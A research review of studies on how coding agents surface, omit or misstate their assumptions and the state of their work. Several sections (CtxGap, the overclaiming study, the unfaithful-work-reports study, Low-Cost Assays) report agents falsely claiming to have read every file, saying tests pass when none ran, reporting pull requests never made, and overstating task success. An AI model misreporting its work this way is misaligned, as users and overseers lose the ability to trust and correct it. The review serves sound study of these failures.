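Wu scores a list by its precision (the share of its entries that match the reference list) and its recall (the share of the reference list that it covers). F1 combines the two in one number, which is high only if both are high:

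F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two rules define a match between an entry and a reference assumption. Under the lenient rule, both must belong to the same category, and no other entry can have already matched that assumption. Under the strict rule, their descriptions must also be similar enough to refer to the same decision, which a program judges by comparing the sentences.

The function that finds two numbers with a given sum shows how much this matters. Its reference list has the four assumptions already described: returning positions (data format), stopping at the first pair and returning an empty list if there is none (both error policy), and using a hash map (performance). Suppose a model produced these five entries:

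| Entry in the invented list | Category | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns positions, not the numbers | Data format | Match | Match |
| Uses a hash map for speed | Performance | Match | Match |
| Lets Python raise its usual error if the target isn't a number | Error policy | Match | No match |
| Treats a list with fewer than two numbers as having no pair | Input validation | No match | No match |
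| Doesn't check that the list holds only integers | Input validation | No match | No match |

Under the lenient rule, three of the five entries match, so precision is 0.60. They cover three of the four reference assumptions, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Under the strict rule, only two entries match, so precision falls to 0.40, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.44.

The lenient rule gives credit for the entry about Python's error, although a user reading this list wouldn't learn that the function stops at the first pair or what it returns if it finds none. Both rules penalise the entry about short lists, which describes a real choice, because the reference list omits it. Low precision therefore doesn't always mean that a model invented assumptions.

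### Asking for a list and requiring an audit

Wu compared four ways of prompting a model on 30 tasks. Asking it to list assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41. Asking it to reason first gave 0.56, and the full two-phase prompt, with its list of decisions, alternatives and fixed records, gave 0.59. Having the model write the questions it would ask before coding gave only 0.37, but the comparison is biased against this method because the reference list contains choices that the code made.

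The 0.41 is the nearest thing to a score for "state your assumptions", and it suggests that a plain request leaves out a lot that the same model could find. Most of the improvement seems to come from reasoning before answering, not from the record. The last step from 0.56 to 0.59 could easily be chance with so few tasks. Wu describes these experiments as preliminary and doesn't say which model or matching rule they used, so they can't be compared directly with the main results on all 180 tasks:

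| Method | Lenient F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the comments in the code, without a model | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen 32B combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

The lenient score of 0.816 is less impressive than it looks, because a program could score about the same without reading the code. Four of the six categories each appear in at least 75 percent of the tasks. If the program listed one assumption from each of those four categories for every task, about 572 of its 720 entries would match, for an F1 of about 0.82. The combined models keep at most one entry per category and average 3.8 entries per task, so their lists look much like the program's.

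The strict score is more informative, because a blind list couldn't describe the particular decisions. An F1 of 0.66 means that the combined models found about 450 of the 676 reference assumptions, and about 450 of their 689 entries were right. The score is still rough, because Wu chose the similarity threshold by labelling 30 pairs of descriptions by hand, and the program matched only 24 of those labels. The combined models' descriptions also had to be reconstructed afterwards for the comparison.

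GPT-4o's higher scores are little evidence of accuracy, because GPT-4o also wrote the reference lists. They are more useful as a check on consistency. Wu used the same extraction prompt for the reference lists and the test, at the least random output setting, yet GPT-4o's strict score against its own lists was 0.806. Some of the difference between the lists comes from removing duplicates and correcting a few entries by hand, but a user who runs the same audit twice probably shouldn't expect identical lists.

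The models did worst on the categories where a missed assumption can do the most harm. None of them scored above 0.67 on persistence or 0.54 on security, even under the lenient rule, although the benchmark has so few of these assumptions that the figures are very uncertain. In one of Wu's examples, the model misses that the program keeps its users only in memory, because the only evidence in the code is "users = {}". In another, it reports that login tokens expire after an hour when the code contains no expiry. This false report is worse than an omission because the model has told the user that a protection exists.

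### What finished code can't show

All the models in Wu's test date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. But even a better model would be listing the assumptions after the code was written, because the extraction prompt takes finished code as its input, although Wu describes the code and the list as the output of a single step. The model that fills in the record may not even be the one that wrote the code.

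This casts particular doubt on the field where the model gives its reason for a choice. An auditor can see that a function uses a hash map and could have compared every pair of numbers instead, but not whether the model weighed the two options or just wrote the familiar solution. Any reason the model gives is a plausible explanation of the code, not a record of how the model wrote it.

Finished code also leaves out much of what a coding agent does. For example, an agent may delete a file because it assumes nobody needs it, or skip a test because it assumes the failure is unrelated. Wu's tasks don't test assumptions like these because each task involves only one short program.

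### Recording choices before the work

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for doing calculations in theoretical physics rather than writing software. Before the main agent derives anything, it must record its reading of the problem, its definitions and conventions, and the range of cases in which it claims the result will hold. These entries go in a ledger that agents can add to but can't erase from. Every later step lists the entries it depends on, so if an assumption turns out to be wrong, the researcher can trace which results rest on it.

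When the main agent proposes an answer, a separate verifier agent searches the whole ledger for assumptions that the main agent overlooked or strengthened without saying so. The researcher gets the answer only after the verifier approves it. A coding harness could use the same arrangement, with the verifier reading the changes to the files.

Morgensztern and colleagues say the system has spotted inconsistencies in prompts more reliably than ordinary chat interfaces, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that nobody can examine an assumption until an agent has written it down, and that the agent may not recognise that it made a choice. The verifier is another language model, so it could miss the same choice.

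*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a code editor extension built on Claude Code that has the programmer make the choices. The programmer enters a goal, such as restricting who can see the papers in a conference management system. Aporia then shows five yes-or-no questions at a time, for example whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. It records each answer in a "Decision Bank", which the programmer can edit, and writes a set of tests for each answer. An agent changes the code only after these steps.

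Fourteen programmers each did one task with Aporia and one with ordinary Claude Code, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code or the app, they described the rules their program enforced. On average, 4.7 percent of the rules they described after using Aporia contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 percent after using Claude Code. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said it had raised points they hadn't considered.

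The study measured what people understood about their programs, which is what a user wants from a list of assumptions. But it found a clear benefit only for the rules participants described. Their programs also enforced rules they didn't mention, an average of 1.7 with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, and that difference could be due to chance. The Decision Bank holds the programmer's answers, so it can't reveal a choice that Aporia never asked about. Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge this risk and let users add their own decisions, which helps only if the user thinks of them.

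### Checking whether a question matters

CONTRA (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another research tool, selects which questions to ask by testing whether the answers would change the program. A model first generates as many questions as it can about a request, with two plausible answers to each. It then drops questions unrelated to the program's behaviour. It also drops those the request already answers, but only if it can cite the words that answer them.

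For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. If the two answers lead to different outputs on any input, CONTRA keeps the question. This test comes close to implementing Wu's condition that an alternative must behave differently. CONTRA then asks the user up to five of these questions, one at a time, and skips any that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

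*Ask or Assume?* takes a simpler approach, with one agent looking for missing information and another writing the code. Fang and colleagues compared it with CONTRA and with a direct prompt that let the agent either ask a question or write the program. They used 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and GPT-4o judged whether each question matched one on a reference list. The scores below are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

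| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-5.5 asked good questions but far too few, with 59.3 percent precision and 15.1 percent recall. CONTRA raised its recall to 36.7 percent, while precision fell to 50.2 percent. So a fairly recent model could find many more of the gaps than it asked about with the direct prompt. Even with CONTRA, the agents missed more than 60 percent of the reference questions.

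Better questions improved the finished programs only slightly. The share that passed the tests rose from 62.5 to 64.6 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 56.1 to 57.3 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models may have guessed many of the answers correctly without asking, or failed to follow the answers they received.

On larger tasks, *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports a bigger gain. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands on a version of SWE-bench Verified with information missing from the tasks. A system with a separate agent to detect the missing information solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a repository issue with missing details may be impossible to solve without an answer from the user, while a short programming task often has an obvious default.

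CONTRA's checks take a lot of computation because each question can require six programs. Fang and colleagues also tested a version that checks a question only when it is about to ask it. This cut the number of checks by 66 to 96 percent and hardly changed the F1 of three models, but Gemini's fell from 50.5 to 35.7 percent. Both versions compare outputs, so they would probably reject a useful question about speed or about whether data should survive a restart.

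### A filled field or a disclosure?

A model can easily fill in a field in the right format, but the entry may not tell the user anything useful. The best evidence on whether such entries are useful comes from a Claude Code plugin that Fang and colleagues built on CONTRA. When the agent finishes a task, one model extracts the decisions from the agent's report. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the request and the changed code without seeing that report. The plugin merges the two lists and explains what the request left open, what the agent did and what it could have done instead.

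Fang and colleagues tested the plugin on 40 small changes from six Python projects. Half of the changes had incomplete requests. Without the plugin, the agent's final replies contained 70 decisions but gave all three pieces of information for only two of them. With the plugin, they did so for 31 of 67. The plugin hardly changed how many decisions the replies contained, but it improved how well they explained each one. This helps users, who can act on a decision when the reply names an alternative. More than half of the explanations were still incomplete, although some concerned extra or postponed work, for which there may have been no alternative reading to give.

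The plugin's merged lists contained 262 decisions. The independent review found 116 that the agent's own report hadn't mentioned, the agent reported 89 that the review missed, and 57 appeared in both, so neither source came close to a complete list. The plugin matches entries partly by their wording, so it may have counted some decisions twice, which would make the two lists look more different than they were. Fang and colleagues don't report whether people checked that the 262 decisions were real or important. Claude Opus 5 both did the reviews and graded the final replies.

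In one of their examples, a developer asks for support for Brotli, a compression format, in a Python library for web requests. The agent reports that it has added Brotli and updated the documentation. The plugin's entry shows that the new code advertises every format that another library supports, including zstd, although the developer asked only for Brotli. The entry includes a test that passes on the agent's version and fails on a Brotli-only version. This makes the entry useful because the developer can run the test instead of relying on the model's account of its own work.

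Other fields are much harder to check. AssumptionMiner doesn't verify the reason a model gives for a choice, and Wu's evaluation doesn't examine whether the assumptions it rates as severe are the ones users care about. Even a correct label may not help much, since agents in the engineering-brief study marked assumptions in most of the specifications they got right. Required fields therefore seem most useful when they contain something a user or a program can test, such as an alternative and an input on which it would behave differently.

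People can fill in fields without thinking, too. One participant in the Aporia study admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, and the Decision Bank recorded it even though the system had no data about mentoring or funding. Aporia's tests might have revealed this, but 11 of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests.

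## How much of what an agent knows reaches its final report?

Coding agents can answer nearly any question about their own work, but a reader who has only their reports can answer about half. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* with a benchmark called CtxGap. Given the same 4,799 questions, a reader with only the reports answered 52.0 percent correctly, and a reader with the full record of each run answered 92.7 percent correctly. The agents themselves scored 93.6 percent when asked directly.

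Suppose an agent changes what a tool prints, assuming that no other script reads the output. Its final report could omit the assumption. It could also say only that the agent "made some assumptions about the output", which is too vague for the user to act on, or falsely claim that the agent checked every script when it opened none. An instruction to state assumptions mainly addresses omission, and an agent could still respond to it with a vague or false statement.

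Most of the research covers what agents did and what their tests showed. Only CtxGap gives separate figures for assumptions, and those are based on 102 questions.

### The same questions, with and without the record

Xu and colleagues used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the user gave four instructions in turn: investigate without changing any code, implement a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model searched the full record for facts about the state of the work, such as a failed test, a rejected option or an assumption. It wrote questions and reference answers about a sample of these facts. The same model, without the reference answers, then answered the questions from different parts of the record, and a judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

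| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| What the terminal displayed | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The model's reasoning added less than four points, so most of the missing information was in the commands the agent ran and their output. A user could find about half of it in the terminal, but would have to read four times as much text.

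The 23.9 percent applies to a user who steps away and reads only the last message. It understates the agents' reporting a little, because they had already reported on the earlier stages and had no reason to repeat that information. An agent that gets one instruction and writes one report would presumably cover more.

The agents' own score of 93.6 percent shows that they could provide the information when asked specific questions. An agent told to "state your assumptions" has to identify the relevant facts without a question pointing to them, so its answer could be much less complete.

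HY4-preview, which wrote and answered the questions, may have favoured details that few users need, such as script names, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. When DeepSeek-v4-flash did all the measuring on the same runs, the gap was 39.8 points instead of 40.7. It was still 36.9 points for 74 questions that both models judged not to depend on exact names or commands. It was 36.1 points for 125 questions that both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, though no human checked that judgment.

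### After a question about risk

Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug in 30 of the 37 tasks. At the end of those runs, the reader scored 57.1 percent with the reports and 91.9 percent with the full record, a gap of 34.8 points. The reader scored lower with the reports in 28 of the 30 tasks.

These agents had just been told to assess the remaining risk, which is close to being told to state their assumptions, because many of the risks in a patch are assumptions that could be wrong. The 34.8-point shortfall in the reports therefore remained after a direct request for disclosure. As Xu and colleagues point out, it can't show whether agents hide known risks when nobody asks.

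The request may well have helped. Across all 37 tasks, the gap fell from 43.9 points after the testing stage to 34.5 after the risk stage. But each stage had its own questions and every run included the request, so we can't tell how much of the drop the request caused.

One of the missed facts came from a Django task. The agent's new code called a method that some custom user classes don't have, in effect assuming that they all did. On a site with such a class, someone who changed their password and then returned on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent had worked this out during the risk stage, but its reports didn't explain what would trigger the error, so the user, who had asked about risk, didn't learn of the assumption. The reader failed the question in all three attempts with the reports and passed in all three with the full record.

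Other missing facts matter less. In a task on the testing tool pytest, the agent temporarily undid its own changes to get a baseline, hit a shell error, restored the changes and tried again. Its reports gave the eventual baseline results but left out the failed attempt. Many users wouldn't mind this omission.

### Mentioned too vaguely to use

Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover fully from the reports. With the sample weighted to represent the whole gap, one person attributed 55.4 percent of it to facts the agent had mentioned in too little detail and 42.1 percent to facts it hadn't mentioned at all. The other person's figures were 59.2 and 33.7 percent. The margins of error are too wide to say that too little detail accounts for more than half of the gap, but it clearly accounts for a large part.

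Xu and colleagues then tested whether another mention would help. For 99 facts that the agents had mentioned too vaguely, they added either a related mention or evidence from the record. Three reader models did no better with the extra mention than with the original reports (a change of -0.2 points, with a confidence interval from -2.7 to 2.5). They scored 18.9 points higher with the evidence than with the mention. Part of that gain arose because Xu and colleagues knew the answers when they chose the evidence, and some of it nearly contained the answer. Without the 11 clearest cases, the gain was 13.8 points.

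The same problem could easily arise with assumptions. An agent might write "I made some assumptions about error handling" without telling the user what it assumed. "The function returns an empty list when no pair fits; I could make it raise an error" gives the user something to accept or change. The *Ambig-DS* answers that only named the chosen column were too vague in much the same way. An evaluation that searches reports for the word "assumption" would give credit for the vague sentence about error handling.

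### Can a different report close the gap?

Xu and colleagues also compared ways of writing the report, on tasks set aside for this purpose. They kept the agent's original reports and added a summary written with access to the full record. They measured how well the reader recovered facts that the original reports left out and that nobody could infer from them.

| Addition to the original reports | Missing facts recovered |
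|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| A general summary of progress | 3.1% |
| A summary in a fixed structure | 28.1% |
| A summary focused on priority categories | 60.2% |
| The same focus, at about the length of the general summary | 11.0% |

Asking for a general summary recovered almost none of the missing facts. Asking for a focused summary recovered far more, but that summary was about 3.6 times as long. When the two summaries were roughly the same length, the focused one raised recovery by about eight points and still left out nearly nine in ten of the missing facts.

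In another experiment, a model rewrote the whole set of reports at about the original length. Readers scored 67.2 percent with the original reports, 75.5 percent with an ordinary rewrite and 75.7 percent with a rewrite focused on the priority categories. So the agents could have conveyed more at the same length, but telling the model what to prioritise made no measurable difference. These rewrites show what is possible with the full record at hand, but not what an agent would write if a user asked it for a better report.

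The priority categories were failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment, because those accounted for most of the missing information in an earlier set of runs. Assumptions weren't a priority category, so a structure designed to convey as many facts as possible may leave out the few assumptions that would change the user's mind.

For the 102 questions about assumptions, the agents' own answers scored 38.4 points higher than the reader's answers from the reports. This gap is close to the average for all questions (41.6 points). With a general summary added, the gap was still 39.4 points, so asking for a summary is probably not a good substitute for asking about assumptions.

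Readers sometimes missed an assumption because the reports had led them to a wrong answer. Such answers made up 17.6 percent of the gap for assumptions, the highest share of any category, compared with 10.8 percent overall. The figure for assumptions comes from only 48 of them, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

These questions also cover only assumptions that a model could find in the record. They may miss conventions that an agent followed out of habit, so the true gap for implicit assumptions is probably larger.

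Xu and colleagues ran a rough test of whether the missing facts would change what a supervisor does. A language model played the supervisor and wrote its next instruction, first from the reports alone and then with one extra fact. The instruction changed in 71.8 percent of cases when the fact was missing from the reports, but also in 52.5 percent when the supervisor could already have known it, so much of the change was a reaction to any extra text. In a small manual check, only one of seven instructions explicitly addressed the added fact.

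### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions of developers working in their own repositories, rather than scripted tasks like CtxGap's. It compared each agent's final message with the log of its tool calls. On average, the messages referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. A model given only the final message reconstructed the types of action with an average F1 of 0.20.

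These numbers describe actions, not assumptions, and mostly reflect how short the messages are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical message, with four claims, could cover no more than 7 percent of the 59 actions in a typical session. "I ran the tests after every change" would count as one action even if it described ten. Even a reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions would have an F1 score of only 0.13. A good report can leave out many actions, such as opening a file, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the report was bad.

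According to the paper's abstract, the figures do not depend on whether the session later needed correction. But in the detailed results, messages were 1.6 percentage points less complete when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small for a user to judge a session by how much the agent left out.

The agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of the steps they had planned. When they kept to the plan, the sequence of actions in the final message tended to match the log. The further they departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). If an agent told to state its assumptions before coding changes course halfway through, its final report might therefore repeat the assumptions it started with instead of those in the finished code. This is a guess, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined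 only types of action.

They also tried to measure false statements by having a model check whether the log supported each claim, but the model was too lenient. It accepted 67 percent of 99 claims, while a human coder accepted 36 percent. The sample wasn't representative, so we can't use either number to estimate how often agents make false claims. In one case, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one.

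### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false statements more reliably by using a program to check whether agents had read the files they were given. They asked agents running 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code for a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that it can give part of the work).

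In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Its report was misleading in 80.4 percent of those runs. In 52.8 percent, it falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 percent, it made no such claim but didn't mention the gap. In the remaining 19.6 percent, it admitted that its review was incomplete.

The study is relevant to an instruction to state assumptions because its prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. The agents did describe their scope, but they were often wrong. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and claimed to have read all 240 in full. Another, running GPT-5.6-terra, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a service. That was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and a user would probably assume it had read the rest. By contrast, an agent running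 Claude Opus 5 gave the number of proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The models failed in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it admitted the gap 41 percent of the time and falsely claimed a full review the other 59 percent. Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in 65.9 percent of its incomplete reviews and made an explicit false claim in only 9.8 percent. Asking for disclosure might therefore help more with Grok, which usually said nothing about the gap, than with Claude, which already described its coverage, though often falsely.

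Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had at least touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8 percent, but their disclosure showed users where the review needed more attention.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to use subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. The user was still better off, because the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183.

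These results concern what the agent did, but an agent that reviews a service without opening 85 of its files is also assuming they contain nothing important, which it could have checked by reading them. The rates come from demanding tasks, because Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

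On small repositories, agents made far fewer misleading reports. *Low-Cost Assays* compared each agent's final message with its log and counted three problems: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI had one of these problems in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations had none. Agents in the same study differed much more in how they handled a user's false claim. In six replies each, Codex always went along with the claim without mentioning that the repository contradicted it, while Claude Code never did. This result is more relevant to assumptions, because the agent was acting on a false premise and had the means to correct it.

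Model developers also track false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards (documents describing a model's tests and known problems) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Both labels concern finished work, so an agent could do well on such a measure without disclosing any assumptions.

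### When an assumption becomes a false claim

An agent can also turn an assumption into a false statement by reporting it as a fact. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user's database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to use them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code was discarding every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had assumed its code worked. If it had written "I expect this to create the tables, but I haven't run it", the user would have known what to check.

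Yang and colleagues sampled reports from the same collection of developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, and people checked them against the agents' records. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond what the records supported. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, which is the best available estimate for everyday work. Some of these claims may have been true, since an agent can be right about something it never checked.

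To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into four categories:

- **Misreported observations:** the agent misdescribes what it saw.
- **Misattributed evidence:** it cites evidence that doesn't belong to the claim.
- **Overstated task success:** it reports that something is complete or works when the records don't establish this.
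- **Faulty technical explanations:** it gives a wrong or unsupported account of how or why something happens.

Overstated success made up 69.3 percent of the claims. That share may be inflated, because users quickly notice when a feature doesn't work as claimed but are less likely to challenge a wrong explanation of a fix that works. None of the four categories is specifically about assumptions, but the database example shows how an untested assumption can become a claim of success.

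Correcting these claims took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9 percent of messages in other sessions. Reading that the agent hadn't tested something would often take the user less effort than correcting a claim later, though the study didn't compare the two.

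Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and compare each one with the records that came before it. Its instructions draw on the four categories. On 419 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector scored a macro-F1 of 93.1 percent (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports). GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when given the records but only a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

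A detector like this could catch an agent that reports an assumption as a fact, but not one that leaves the assumption out, because the detector starts from the claims in the report. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the request and the code, as the independent reviewer in Fang and colleagues' plugin did.

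## Why do assumptions go unsaid?

Suppose the earlier agent, which changed what a tool prints, doesn't report its assumption that no other script reads the output. The agent may never have considered other scripts, or it may have considered them and thought the answer obvious. It may have made the choice early and not revisited it when writing the report. The report format may have had no place for assumptions, or another instruction may have discouraged caveats. Training may also have taught the model that confident summaries score better than doubtful ones. The omission looks the same to the user in every case, but each cause would need a different remedy.

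| Explanation | What would support it | What should help | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never notices the choice | The trace mentions no alternative, and outside information changes the result | A test, an independent review or a specific question | Established as one cause |
| It notices, but thinks the choice obvious | The trace dismisses an alternative as not worth mentioning | Asking for alternatives even to obvious choices | Consistent with the data |
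| The choice gets lost over a long run | Agents report early choices less often than equally important late ones | A log kept during the work | Consistent with the data |
| The output format leaves no room | Agents flag more when they get a field or more space | A required section in the report | Established for detail, not for flags |
| Another instruction outweighs disclosure | Agents flag more without that instruction | A rule about which instruction takes priority | Established for questions, not for flags |
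| Training rewarded finished work | Changing only the training changes disclosure | Different training | Consistent with the data |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and training could explain most of the others. For a user, it matters whether the agent didn't notice an assumption or noticed it but didn't report it, because an instruction to state assumptions can directly help only with reporting.

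### Mistakes that agents don't see in their own work

The strongest evidence on what agents notice concerns mistakes, which aren't quite the same as assumptions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November 2026 by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it. Hidden tests checked the work, but the agent wasn't told the results. On average, an agent's final code passed all the tests for 51 percent of the chains.

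The same agents completed 95 percent of the requests when they took them one at a time. With a 95 percent chance of success on each, 20 independent requests would all succeed only 36 percent of the time, so the contrast is less dramatic than it looks. More important here, the agents couldn't tell when they had failed. Cuadron and Gupta had each model review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without naming the author. The reviewers were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones.

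Some models were especially bad at catching their own mistakes. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, but only 37 to 52 percent of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own and 75 percent of other models'. A model that misread a request may well misread it the same way when it reviews the code. An instruction to list assumptions at the end of a run relies on similar self-review.

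A correction from outside helped even when it contained almost no information. In another set of runs, the agent received a message after each failed request that verification had failed, with no other details, and then had one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Restarting the agent without the message didn't help. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

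So agents that could hardly tell whether there was a mistake could sometimes find it once they knew there was one. "State your assumptions explicitly" resembles the message because it implies that the agent has made some, whereas "If uncertain, ask" leaves the agent to judge, as the reviews did. This might be a reason to prefer the first wording, though Cuadron and Gupta tested neither.

Those studies also used fully specified requests, so they measured mistakes that a test could reveal. A test can't reveal a gap in the user's intent unless someone has already decided what the user wants. The missing metrics in *Ambig-DS* are closer to an unnoticed assumption, since agents hardly ever mentioned them in their traces. Together, these results make it safe to say that agents leave some assumptions unsaid because they never notice them, but the results don't show what share of unsaid assumptions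 this explains.

### Assumptions written as facts

Agents often put an assumption into words but treat it as a fact, which falls between noticing a choice and missing it. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning of four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model split the reasoning into separate claims about the task and the code, and an agent checked each claim against the repository and the documentation. The average run contained 191 claims, and at least 9.6 percent of all claims were wrong.

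In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store used here as a cache. It wrote a validation method and stated in its reasoning that the program would call the method when loading the settings. But the program validated only the top-level sections of its settings, so the method never ran. Even if told to state its assumptions, the agent might have left this one out, because it had expressed no doubt about it.

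Treating such claims as settled usually does no harm. Wang and colleagues found that 96.7 percent of successful runs contained at least one false claim. Even in the failed runs, they could link only about one in 26 false claims to a defect in the patch. If an agent reported all 191 claims, a reader would probably miss the one that mattered, and the agent can't easily tell which one that is.

The models were wrong in 5.5 percent of their claims about what the task required, 13.5 percent of those about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7 percent of those about whether a fix would work. SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, so vaguer requests would probably produce more errors about what the task requires. An agent can check the other two kinds of claim. In another task, Qwen3.8 assumed that Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0,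 and it corrected the assumption when its own check failed. Running the code helped the user more than disclosing the assumption would have.

It is harder to show that agents stay silent because they think a choice is obvious. *Ambig-DS* audited traces and found that agents sometimes acknowledge a gap and then don't flag it, but it didn't establish why. An agent that was keeping its report short, or that had learned to sound certain, could leave the same trace.

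### What visible reasoning can't show

Much of this evidence depends on reading the model's reasoning, and researchers often can't read all of it. Wang and colleagues used open-weight models because commercial developers typically don't reveal their models' full reasoning. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) notes that the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's models aren't public. If a trace from GPT-5.4 doesn't mention a gap, the gap may still appear in reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can see. Comparisons of how often different vendors' models detect gaps are therefore unreliable.

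Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its code, so they tested whether the two were connected. They traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims, reran the agent up to the point just before it submitted its work, and told it that a particular claim was wrong. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0 percent). Correcting all the linked claims in a run solved the whole task in only 22 of the 188 failed runs, because other defects remained or the tests missed the repaired behaviour.

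This is good evidence that the agents could have avoided the defects if they had known the facts, but weaker evidence that the written claims caused the defects. Wang and colleagues had worked out a correct patch before they chose which claims to correct, and an agent that learns how the code really behaves might repair the code regardless of what it had written earlier.

A mention of an alternative in a trace is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent considered it, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it didn't. Researchers can learn more by changing what the agent knows or has to report and seeing how its answer changes.

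### Choices made long before the report

Agents make many of their choices early. Wang and colleagues studied runs that averaged 70 steps. Checkable claims about the task made up 29.3 percent of the reasoning in the second tenth of a run and 11.9 percent in the last tenth. Depending on the model, 61 to 77 percent of the claims about how a fix would work came in the first half of a run. In one run, Qwen3.6 settled on part of its solution in the first of 63 steps, before running any commands.

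Towards the end, about half of the remaining claims concerned the requirements, because the agents were comparing their work with the task. That comparison is useful, but it won't remind an agent of its implicit assumptions, because they aren't in the request. An agent could find that it had met every requirement and have no reason to mention what it had assumed.

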